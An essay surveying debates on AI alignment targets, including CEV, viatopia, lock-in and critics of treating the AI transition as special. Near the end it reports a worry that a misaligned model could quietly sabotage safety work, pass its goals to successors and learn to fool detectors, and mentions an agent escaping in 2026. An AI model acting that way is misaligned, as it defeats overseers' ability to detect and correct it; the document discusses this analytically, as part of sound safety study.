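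CEV appeals partly because rivals could agree on it in advance. In Bostrom's example, a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist both accept it because each expects that better-informed people would agree with him.

The builders would still have to make moral choices, starting with whose wishes count. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal on a website about alignment, favours counting everyone now alive because that is a simple boundary many people could accept. A commenter replies that others could argue for weighting people by their current influence, or for including the dead. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, which makes them a poor way to avoid a fight over the project.

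Human wishes may also conflict. *Superintelligence 23*, from the same reading guide, cites the mathematician Olle Häggström's review of Bostrom's book for the common worry that human values can't be faithfully turned into anything coherent. Arbital answers that the AI should leave people alone where they disagree, for example about pizza toppings. If the procedure found no agreement even on not wanting AI to destroy everyone, the programmers would have reason to suspect their method.

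Thomas Cederborg found a flaw in one version of CEV that shows how much can depend on a detail. In this version, the extrapolated people bargain with one another, and if the talks fail, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose 99% of people would create a heaven for everyone, but 1% sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the 99%, failed talks are worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1% could therefore demand all the resources of the future in return for not creating hell. In a note added to Arbital's account of CEV in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who might miss this point, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

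As a safeguard, Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", who would see the outcome first and answer only yes or no. But he noted that many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by America in 2000, so a judge might veto an improvement.

In 2004, Yudkowsky ranked choosing what the AI should do midway in theoretical difficulty, below designing a goal for an AI that wouldn't wipe out humanity. He compared arguing about that choice early to planning the victory party before the revolution. However, he thought few projects would fail at this last step only because few would get that far, and he observed that most successful revolutions had failed at that point.

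Russell's proposal, a machine that stays uncertain about its true objective, requires less. The machine learns what people prefer from their behaviour. Suppose it assigns a 60% chance to a plan being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the machine asks first, and the owner always knows whether the plan is good, the bad plan never goes ahead and asking is worth 6 on average. The machine therefore has a reason to let its owner stop it. A machine certain of its objective would gain nothing by asking.

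That reason is stronger when the owner's judgement is better. If the owner gives the right answer with probability p, asking is worth 10p − 4, which is better than acting at once only if p is above 0.6. People probably exceed that threshold when deciding what they want for dinner, but nobody knows whether they do when deciding how many minds a galaxy should contain. Even a machine that learned everyone's preferences perfectly would need a rule for weighing them against each other, and it would have no way to tell which of them were moral mistakes.

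### No reliable method for philosophy

All these proposals leave hard questions to later reasoning, so somebody has to be able to recognise good reasoning. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) and related essays, the computer scientist Wei Dai argues that people lack a reliable method for settling philosophical questions. Mathematicians can check a proof and scientists can run an experiment, but philosophers have no comparable test, and their debates can go on indefinitely. He describes philosophy as a slow, very general way of working on problems that people have not yet found a faster way to solve. People can evidently do philosophy to some extent, but they don't understand how they do it well enough to teach it to a machine.

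If developers try to make AI find the right values by training it to give philosophical answers that people find convincing, it may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, and people would have no independent way to check its answers. Arbital compares people who accept coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to find out, but if Wei Dai is right, moral philosophy has no such agreed method.

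Someone about to commit the future to one set of values needs to know when the reasoning behind that choice is good enough to stop, and Wei Dai thinks nobody can yet tell. People can make progress before they understand how they do it. Mathematicians, for example, proved theorems for more than two thousand years before anyone wrote down a complete formal account of proof. But they could correct their errors later, and someone who has committed the future to one set of values may not be able to.

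### Whether the difficulty matters now

It is counterintuitive that a happy, free and peaceful civilisation could be a failure. *how hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of the first Forethought essay on LessWrong, describes a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10% chance of a truly best future and otherwise extinction in a few hundred years. The essayists say their intuitions strongly favour the guarantee, but they think those intuitions are mistaken.

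Preferring the guarantee shows only that the common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.1, so almost nine-tenths of the possible value could still be lost. To count that utopia as mostly great, a person would also have to turn down the 50–50 gamble. Many people surely would, but they might do so because they think it wrong to risk everyone's death for an improvement, rather than because of how good they think the two futures are. A scale built from gambles cannot separate these reasons. Someone could therefore accept that the target is small on this scale and still think that humanity should aim for the common-sense utopia, which would make choosing an outcome much easier.

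People who are unsure which moral view is right also have to choose a method for putting different views on a common scale, which is itself a philosophical problem. Forethought compares two options. The safer one offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of eutopia and extinction. The bolder one offers a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The safer option wins by a wide margin under one method, while the bolder one wins under another.

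A commenter on the LessWrong summary argued that people should first solve alignment and make sure that whoever commands the first powerful AI is basically well-intentioned, and that this person would then arrange something like Ord's long reflection. The commenter found the questions fascinating but thought different answers would probably not change what alignment researchers do today. The reply was that the questions do matter, although the work is exploratory and nobody yet knows how much progress is possible.

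Even if a long reflection took place, the people in power might ignore its conclusions, and some of the best options might already be gone. MacAskill and Moorhouse think space settlement could begin within years or decades if AI drives very rapid industrial growth, and that early settlers would capture nearly all the resources that will ever be available. Someone also has to choose how to reflect, and a bad method could lock in a bad answer.

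The answers can also affect what people do now. If even well-informed people would never agree about values, a person who cares about the outcome has some reason to seek personal power. In Forethought's example, a person who starts with a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold adds about a millionth of the future's potential value, judged by that person's standards. If people would broadly agree under good conditions, the same person could achieve an equal gain by raising humanity's chance of survival by one part in 100,000, assuming a surviving civilisation achieves 10% of its potential. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is feasible, so they advise against seeking power.

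They also suggest a precaution that does not require knowing the right answer. Some moral views could be almost fully satisfied with a tiny share of the universe's resources, so humanity could set aside a small share for each of them while taking very little from the rest.

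## The case that the two problems cannot be separated

People who think the two problems cannot be separated believe that most important decisions about advanced AI are about both the outcome and the route to it. For example, setting aside resources for several moral views is a decision about the outcome. It is also a decision about the route, because people would have to make it before one group owned everything. What people want affects which route they should take, and the route affects what they can still achieve and even what they will come to want. Political philosophers argued about this long before anyone applied it to AI.

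### Blueprints and repairs

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper distinguished two ways of reforming a society. A *utopian engineer* draws up a blueprint of the ideal state and then works out how to build it. A *piecemeal engineer* looks for the worst existing problems and tackles them one at a time. Econlib, an economics website, describes the piecemeal method as a cycle of small adjustments in which people learn from each result before making the next.

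*The Politics of Democracy*, an early discussion of Popper's work, quotes his warning that rebuilding a whole society "demands a strong centralized rule of a few". He also thought those few would learn little from their mistakes, because nobody can tell which change caused which result when everything changes at once. Finally, the work would take longer than a lifetime, and if people's idea of the ideal changed along the way, earlier generations would have made sacrifices for a society that nobody wanted any more.

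The political philosopher John Rawls held that reformers need an ideal. His *ideal theory* describes a perfectly just society, assuming that people comply with its principles and that conditions are favourable. *Nonideal theory* is about which steps against actual injustice are permissible, politically possible and likely to work. Rawls put ideal theory first because he thought nonideal theory would otherwise have no aim.

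The economist Amartya Sen objected that people can tell which way is up without knowing where Everest is. A review for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, explains that this doesn't satisfy Rawls's followers because someone who only walks uphill may end up on a low hill, a *local optimum*, and never reach the highest mountain.

### Gaus's landscape

The philosopher Gerald Gaus took up this dispute in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). An example with five possible societies illustrates his point. They are in a row, each one reform away from its neighbours, and they score 3, 5, 4, 2 and 9 for justice. People live in the first. One reform raises their score from 3 to 5. The next would lower it to 4, so people who accept only improvements will stay at 5. They would have to live through the societies that score 4 and 2 to reach the one that scores 9.

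If each step takes a generation, people who leave 5 lose four points on the way and then gain four points in every generation they spend at 9. The 9 is an estimate, though, because nobody has lived in that society. Suppose the estimate has a 30% chance of being right, and the society otherwise scores 2. Its expected score is then 4.1, so people who can't turn back should stay at 5 however long the future lasts. If they can turn back, a failed attempt loses them 11 points in total by the time they are back at 5, and trying is worthwhile on average if a good society would last at least eight generations. Whether an uncertain ideal is worth pursuing therefore depends partly on whether people can go back if it fails.

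The scores rise and fall sharply because institutions affect one another. In a reply to critics, Gaus (2018) considered a society that must organise public goods, private goods, incomes and employment. It can use a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote for each, which gives 81 combinations. The society currently uses a bureaucracy for public goods and markets for the other three, which scores 50. The ideal combination scores 100 and uses a market for private goods and democratic votes for the other three.

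Putting public goods to a vote would bring this society closer to the ideal. But while incomes remain unequal, the wealthy might control the vote, and the score could fall to 40. Letting a bureaucracy set incomes might raise the score to 60 but would move the society further from the ideal. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice". It would not arise if the four areas had no effect on one another, because people could then improve each one separately and reach the ideal without lowering the score.

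Gaus also doubts that people can know the ideal's score in advance. He expects them to revise it as they get closer and learn how unfamiliar institutions work: "As we approach the ideal, it changes before our eyes". Consulting people with different outlooks helps a society see further, but the *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) notes that these people also disagree about what to look for.

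The Choice is less common if reformers can find steps that reduce injustice now and also lead towards an ideal. Removing injustices may teach people what a just society would be like. But a society that builds superintelligence knows even less about its destination than earlier reformers did, and it may not be able to turn back.

### Agreeing on a direction

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016, revised 2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn try to give policy advice without an agreed ideal. They ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change the weight people give to a goal, whatever weight they gave it before. The change can depend on the starting weight, but in the simplest case it is the same for everyone. For example, the weight given to economic equality might go from 8 to 9 for an egalitarian and from 2 to 3 for a libertarian. They call this a "vector field" approach because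 it assigns a direction of change to every starting point.

The method is useful only if the arrows follow a pattern, and Bostrom and his co-authors give several cases where they think the arrows do. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of extinction, so anyone who cares about fairness has a reason to give her a share of the benefits. Generosity also takes a smaller share of output in a richer world. Paying everyone on Earth $40,000 a year would cost about $300 trillion, almost four times the world's output in 2017. If the economy grew to 75 times its 2017 size, the same payments would take only 5% of output, so even slightly generous people would have a reason to support them.

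Some of their conclusions concern how decisions are made. For example, an AI that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything would make consent a poor test of whether a deal is fair. They suggest that a person's agreement might count only if the person had a capable AI adviser. They also want decision-makers to be wise, technically competent and able to act quickly, and they list these requirements alongside good outcomes, such as benefits for everyone and protection for digital minds.

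An arrow shows which direction to go, but not how far to go or what to give up. The egalitarian and the libertarian are still six points apart. The requirements also conflict. One is that somebody be able to set up a world authority or intensive global surveillance if nothing else would prevent catastrophe, and another is that power not become needlessly concentrated.

Even the best speed for developing superintelligence depends on what people value. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who hope superintelligence will save their own lives have a reason to want it soon, whereas someone who cares mainly about civilisation's eventual achievements has less reason to hurry. This counts against treating the transition as a purely practical problem, because two people with the same forecasts could reasonably want different routes.

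### A waystation instead of a destination

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) rejects both of Popper's methods. He thinks utopian planning fails because every generation has been confident about the perfect society and wrong in ways its descendants found obvious. He also thinks piecemeal planning, which the futurist Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism", gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. His alternative is viatopia, which he compares to the higher ground that lost travellers should climb to see where to go next.

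Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests a provisional list of *societal primary goods*, which would help a society whatever future its people were aiming for:

- plentiful material wealth
- advanced science and technology
- enough cooperation to prevent wars and other contests that leave everyone worse off
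- ways for people to benefit from trading with one another
- a very small risk of catastrophe

A society with terrible aims would find these goods just as useful. MacAskill also wants conditions that help people steer towards good futures. They should keep many options open, be able and willing to reflect on their values, and make decisions in ways that help them achieve what they value. Better arguments should win out over time, and the arrangement should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. Unlike the long reflection as Ord describes it, a viatopia need not last for centuries, since superintelligence might do a lot of reflecting quickly.

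His exact definition of a viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least 0.5, on the scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. A society with a 55% chance of a future worth 0.95 and a 45% chance of extinction would qualify, at 0.52, while one certain to become a pleasant, stable utopia worth 0.4 would not. The definition allows much more danger than the list of goods suggests.

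In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked MacAskill whether the idea of viatopia was vacuous. MacAskill replied that it was a framework for organising people's thinking, but did lead to different advice. A utopian might build a favourite moral theory into an AI and put it in charge. Someone focused on urgent problems might race to superintelligence to cure disease. A person aiming for viatopia would accept slower cures in return for a lower risk of a permanently bad future.

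Wiblin pointed out that an AI about to kill everyone is an urgent problem too. MacAskill answered that piecemeal planning would still give no reason to rank it above poverty or disease. This seems too harsh, since a piecemeal planner can compare numbers of deaths. The difference is clearer for dangers that harm few people at first, such as a regime slowly making itself impossible to remove.

The link between the two problems is clearest in MacAskill's disagreement with people who want to concentrate power for the sake of safety. If many groups could each destroy the world, a single powerful body might be the safest way through the transition. MacAskill says this is "not an insane view", but he opposes it because any single ruler probably has mistaken moral views, and a ruler without equals hears few objections to them. People who have won total power, such as Stalin and Mao, were also far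 worse than average. For similar reasons, he thinks a coalition of democracies could build superintelligence more safely than one country (Wiblin, 2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*). Any one democracy might turn authoritarian, but they probably wouldn't all do so.

### How the route can fix the destination

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues against the view that survival is the only thing anyone today can affect for very long because the effects of everything else will fade. He looks for events that could easily have gone another way, whose effects would last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and would predictably make the future better or worse.

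He adopts a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in feature can still change. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after building aligned superintelligence, its system of government might still change many times, but the range of likely futures would have narrowed.

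MacAskill thinks societies have kept changing for reasons that new technology could remove:

| What has kept societies changing | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| Institutions drift away from their founders' goals | AI systems enforce a constitution indefinitely |
| Rulers die | Digital minds don't age, and medicine may end ageing in people |
| New generations reject old values | People design the preferences of AI systems, and perhaps of their children |
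| People change their minds | People alter their own minds to make a belief permanent |
| Inventions and disasters upset the existing order | Nothing important remains to be invented, and forecasts are much better |
| Rivals compete for power | One country or small group dominates the world |
| Armies conquer territory | Defence becomes far easier than attack |

A dominant country could make a constitution permanent by training an AI to understand and enforce it, giving that AI authority over police and military robots, and storing copies of the AI in several places. When newer systems replaced it, officials could reload the original to check that the new ones were still faithful to the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify how the other's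 systems worked.

Lock-in can happen without looking like oppression. A dictator who could design his subjects would not need to watch them, because they would sincerely support him. Free societies could also entrench their mistakes by giving each new generation the moral views of the day. In space, defence might be so much easier than attack that the first owners of a star system could keep it forever. If governments auctioned the stars, whoever was richest then could stay richest indefinitely.

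The process could begin before any of these technologies is ready. A government that is secure for ten years might use that time to secure its power for the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. If the government had a 10% chance of losing power in each of these periods, it would have a 35% chance of lasting through ten of them, or about 10,000 years. If the risk started at 10% and halved with each period, it would have about an 81% chance of never losing power. A long reflection would need a similar fall in risk, so the methods that could protect it could also protect a tyranny.

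MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely its possible values are spread. He attributes most of this reduction to causes other than extinction and AI takeover. The figure is a judgement, and history offers little support for the idea that outcomes become permanent. MacAskill responds to the point about history by comparing it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. Several of the mechanisms that could make an outcome permanent require AI that reliably does what its owners want, so human rulers would find them harder to use if alignment proves very difficult.

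He also questions whether people can plan to survive first and think about values later. An AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build its own civilisation. Calling this a disaster for the very long run requires judging that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, which is a judgement about end states. But people can object to being killed without making that judgement, and most want to prevent an AI takeover for ordinary reasons like this one.

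Because of path-dependence, some decisions belong to both problems, especially decisions about who holds power, how fast to proceed and what to make irreversible. Some tasks can still be done separately. Testing whether a model deceives its developers doesn't require deciding whether pleasure is the only good, and philosophers can study that question without knowing when the next model will be ready.

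### Whether viatopia contains a hidden end state

MacAskill wants viatopia to suit people with many different moral views, but not everybody wants what is on his list. Someone who loves wilderness may not want ever more technology, and a devout believer may see open debate about values as a threat. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill says he expects that some people would avoid reflection to protect their faith.

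Wei Dai raised a related problem in a comment on MacAskill's essay. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and he thinks the vast majority lack the ability or philosophical training to reflect well on their values. In his view, solving this would take at least a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that was so convincing everyone accepted it. Until then, anyone who designs a debate so that the better arguments win has to decide what makes an argument better, which is part of the specification problem.

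The 0.5 threshold raises the same difficulty, because people with different values would give the same society different scores. Someone content with a pleasant life for everyone might say a society had already passed the threshold, while a hedonist who wanted to fill galaxies with bliss might say the same society was far below it.

Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia" is one proposal for getting around such disagreement. In it, many communities pursue their own ideals, people can leave at any time, and nobody may impose an ideal on others. MacAskill mentions it as a possible viatopia. But people in such a world would still have to decide whether parents may raise children to fear leaving, and whether a digital mind designed to love its community is free to leave.

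A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested keeping every answer provisional forever, calling this viatopia "all the way down". That would turn the waystation into the end state and rule out the hopes of anyone who wants a permanent answer. Viatopia is therefore not neutral, although it excludes much less than a blueprint does. MacAskill accepts a comparison with the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, where the delegates agreed mainly on procedures. Those procedures favoured some outcomes, but later generations could change the procedures.

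### Whether viatopia only moves the problem

David Mathers, another commenter on the essay, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. Gaus's argument that people can judge societies like their own more reliably than very different ones partly answers this. But a society with superintelligence, vast wealth and almost no risk of catastrophe would be very different from today's, so this advantage may be small.

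A good description of the outcome also wouldn't tell people how to reach it. One newsletter reader asked how AI companies and the people their products affect could agree on a plan before irreversible changes begin. Another doubted that any "we" exists to make such a plan, and thought that people who could productively discuss where to go would already have done so. Tristan Katz, commenting on the essay, argued that delaying superintelligence until people can make it safe should be the priority, and worried that attractive visions of life afterwards could distract from this.

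These objections show that viatopia doesn't solve the problems of speed, coordination and control, but it can still help people choose between solutions. For instance, it would give someone designing a worldwide pause a reason to limit the enforcer's powers and make the pause easy to end.

### Whether markets could do the same work

A commenter named Simon suggested that well-regulated markets might be the best path to viatopia, because they let a good future emerge without anyone defining it. He cited the two fundamental theorems of welfare economics. In his view, governments would mainly have to prevent any single superintelligence from dominating and to tax activities that harm others. Designing rules that still work when superintelligent systems try to get around them would be hard, but the task is well defined.

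Toby Ord replied that the theorems do not show that markets maximise social welfare. The first theorem is that, under certain conditions, markets reach a *Pareto-efficient* outcome, in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. A world with one extremely happy person and eight billion miserable ones can meet that standard. The second is that markets can reach any efficient outcome, including the best one, if somebody first redistributes wealth in the right way. Ord observed that reaching the best outcome often depends mostly on the redistribution.

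Simon agreed that redistribution matters, and suggested that existing systems of taxes and transfers might grow along with the economy. His proposal has the advantage of starting from institutions people already understand. MacAskill also counts the ability to trade among his societal primary goods. But the theorems don't determine how much to redistribute, or whether digital minds should have property rights or be owned by others. If early owners can make their wealth permanent, governments will have to answer these questions before the owners become too powerful to tax.

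## Critics who deny that the transition is a special problem

The positions so far all assume that AI will take humanity through an unusual period, that people can influence how it goes, and that a safe way through exists. Four groups of critics reject different parts of this. Some expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. Some expect AI to become extremely powerful but think engineers can make it safe by finding and fixing faults, as they do with other machines. The founders of the company Mechanize think incentives determine which technologies people build, so people cannot choose how the transition goes. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligence, so no safe way through exists.

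### Many slow changes instead of one transition

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent.

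They distinguish four stages. *Invention* produces new AI methods, *innovation* turns the methods into products, and *adoption* is the decision to use a product. *Diffusion* is the slower process in which organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of it. Narayanan gives an example from programming in slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Language models are the invention, and AI code editors are the product. Early users make simple apps for themselves, and the later adaptation is extremely personalised software.

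A breakthrough at one stage may do little to speed up the whole process, because the other stages have their own limits. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Suppose discovering a drug takes two years and testing it takes eight. AI that made discovery 100 times faster would cut the total from ten years to just over eight. Also halving the length of the trials would cut it to about four. Kapoor and his co-authors therefore want researchers to work on the trials and the regulators, and they have founded an organisation to study such bottlenecks.

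If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, hospitals, courts and armies will each go through their own transition, with time to correct mistakes, instead of humanity facing a single one. Nobody would need to choose an end state now. Narayanan and Kapoor compare planning for what comes after the world they describe to trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, applies a mathematical version of the argument to scientific research. An agent repeatedly chooses a hypothesis to test. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a share r of the hypotheses are productive. Its chance of a productive test is β + (1 − β)r. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time.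 A perfect agent, with β = 1, always succeeds, so it is about 5.3 times as fast. Its advantage grows as productive hypotheses become rarer, but never exceeds a factor of ten.

Intelligence also doesn't shorten the tests. In Luuk's simulations, the perfect agent finished in 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, and in 9.4 when each took one.

The limit of ten depends on Luuk's choice of 0.1 for the weaker agent, and his simulated agents can't invent a quicker test or run thousands of tests at once. He also accepts that purely digital work avoids much of the bottleneck. This matters because AI research is done mostly on computers.

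*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, centers on AI research. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious users. Their essay discusses hospital software that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and crime-prediction tools that mostly still rely on decades-old statistics. The reply contends that the boldest users will set the pace, and that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter most. It argues that little prevents an AI company from using its newest model for research. Such a company could reach superintelligence while hospitals were still deliberating, and then use it to remove other bottlenecks, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

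Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how fast developers could gather experience on real roads. The forecasters reply that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. They think the delay came from how little AI learned from each hour of driving, and that later systems could learn more. They agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that no single moment will mark the arrival of recursive self-improvement, but they say a continuous change can still be steep enough to be dangerous.

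The two sides disagree even about how far AI has spread. The forecasters cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

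### What Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded since

New models alone can do little to confirm or refute this theory. The guide warns readers not to become more sympathetic to it after a disappointing release or more sceptical of it after a breakthrough, because the theory predicts that even rapid advances will have slow effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor did make two predictions about AI's abilities. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Dan Schwarz, who runs the forecasting company FutureSearch, says in *AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that AI is now at least competitive with human teams in live tournaments and prediction markets. Matching human teams doesn't refute the forecasting prediction, but it wouldn't take much more progress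 to do so.

The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with these critics about the economy in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026). As evidence that AI's economic effects were slow, he cited average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. But he was much more worried about AI helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

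Kapoor and Narayanan reply to him in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They grant that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They write that they "don't think the AI transition will be smooth by default", and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They propose building *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, through measures such as better security testing and checks on orders of synthetic biological material. They prefer this to restricting access to models because the ones anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones.

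These critics have a precedent. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match, but defenders used them too and ended up with safer systems. The critics also admit that the US government has been bad at this kind of work. If attackers can use a new model immediately and hospitals need years to prepare, then people who worry about the transition are right that speed is a problem.

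They concede the most on recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it. They also thought it wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI and it can't remove them by improving its own design. They added in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved it. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was defending the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. In a note that September, he wrote that people can keep control of AI as long as they remain involved at enough points in the research process. He thinks they could lose control if the process runs entirely without them, and that regulating such a process would be better than limiting computing power.

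AI systems can't run that process yet. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, gave 13 models 45 AI research tasks, and the best model closed an average of 29.7% of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect score. In Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), models trying to discover a new training technique achieved at most 15% of the gains from one that human researchers had published. But AI can speed up research long before it can do research alone. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, although Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful.

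Narayanan's current view therefore has its own transition problem. If safety depends on keeping people involved in AI research, rival companies have to keep them involved even when removing them would speed up the work.

### Making each model safer than the last

Other critics accept that AI may progress quickly but see no special problem, because they expect developers to correct each model's faults before building the next one.

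Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made an early case for this view in an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He thought the arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky relied too much on vague concepts and on a sudden jump in the ability of a single system. He considered it at least as plausible that AI would become more capable, more general and more independent by degrees. The first AI that could do everything a person can would then arrive in a world already full of advanced systems, and people would have seen smaller failures first. He acknowledged, using climate change as an example, that a warning doesn't guarantee a response, but he thought people were still much better off watching the climate change over decades than waking up one day to find it completely different.

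Garfinkel also objected to the argument that AI will probably be dangerous because most possible AI designs are. Engineers don't choose designs at random. If an aeroplane has 100 windows, they can be open or closed in about 10³⁰ combinations, and airlines use the only one in which all are closed. Similarly, he argued that developers might train machines to understand human preferences without being able to specify them, as they had trained machines to recognise faces and fly helicopters without being able to write down exactly how to do either.

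He wanted better arguments before millions of dollars and many careers went into the field, but he still supported its growth. The comparison with aeroplanes is also limited because a model's goals, unlike an open window, are hard to inspect, and training may favour a model that only appears to share its developers' aims.

In a 2025 exchange, one optimist argued that when a chatbot misbehaves, developers can build the next one differently, as engineers do after a bridge falls. The optimist said that no new model would suddenly be able to take over the world, because models are expensive to build and improve smoothly. Each well-behaved model could also help train and monitor the next, which would be only slightly more capable. The optimist compared this process to a mathematical proof by induction, with existing models as the first case. An experiment had already shown that people with help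 from a moderately expert AI could supervise a stronger, misaligned one.

A researcher at Anthropic agreed that current models behave well and that no model was likely to seize power by itself. The researcher's main worry was that a misaligned model doing AI research could quietly sabotage safety work and pass its goals to its successor, leaving any seizure of power to later models. Developers might also detect a fault but be unable to fix it, because training a model against a detector can teach the model to fool the detector.

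A hypothetical example shows why it matters how many flaws developers catch. Suppose each generation of models has a 5% chance of acquiring a dangerous flaw, and developers catch 80% of flaws before the model helps to build its successor. Each generation then has a 1% chance of passing on a flaw, and the chance that none of ten generations does so is about 90%. If more capable models hide their flaws better and developers catch only 20%, that chance falls to about 66%.

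The researchers also disagreed about whether the steps between models stay small. The Anthropic researcher thought that progress is exponential, so the gap between each model and the next keeps growing. Another participant answered that this depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose the length of task that a model completes half the time doubles with each generation, from one hour to two, four and eight. The gap grows when measured in hours. But if the one-hour model can split a two-hour task into two halves, it will complete both 25% of the time, compared with 50% for its successor. The same is true of every later pair of models. The Anthropic researcher doubted that people could always split tasks this way, especially the task of overseeing a system smarter than they are.

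Experience so far supports the optimists on failures that people can see. When an agent escaped in September 2026, OpenAI noticed and had time to stop. But that experience provides little evidence about failures that a model conceals. In the 2025 exchange, the researcher at Anthropic also said that the company still relied heavily on people to catch alignment problems, so nobody had yet tested a long chain in which models do most of the supervising.

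### Whether anyone chooses the route

Mechanize is a company that wants to automate all human work. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), its founders argue that technology follows incentives. Despite the debate over whether AI should assist workers or replace them, they think somebody will build AI that replaces them because it will be far more useful. In their view, a company can only speed this up or leave it to others. They point to inventions that several people made independently at about the same time, and to civilisations that developed along similar lines without contact.

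If these critics are right, an end state that conflicts with the incentives won't be reached, and a careful plan for the transition will fail as soon as somebody finds it profitable to ignore it.

Human cloning seems to be a counterexample. In 1997, scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, and in 2018 a team in China reported cloning monkeys. Without a world government or a single enforceable treaty, dozens of countries have banned cloning to produce babies, and there is no confirmed case of anyone having done it.

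The founders of Mechanize could reply that cloning fits their theory, since it offers little money and no military power. Suppose a clinic could earn $10 million from cloning but had a 50% chance of being caught. A penalty of just over $20 million would deter it. For an AI company that expected to earn $1 trillion and faced the same odds, the penalty would have to exceed $2 trillion, which might be more than the whole company was worth. Governments would have to be able to stop the work itself, because no fine would be large enough. If a government wanted the technology for its own use, other countries would have to stop the work.

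Nuclear weapons are a better comparison because they do confer power. Most countries don't have them, but Kapoor and Narayanan stress that limiting their spread has taken decades of diplomacy, permanent inspections and even military confrontation. These efforts have worked to some extent because the weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan don't think AI has an equivalent. The main techniques are widely known, and a rival state can match the best models within months.

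These critics see a closer parallel in encryption software. The US government restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Court rulings and government decisions eventually removed the restrictions.

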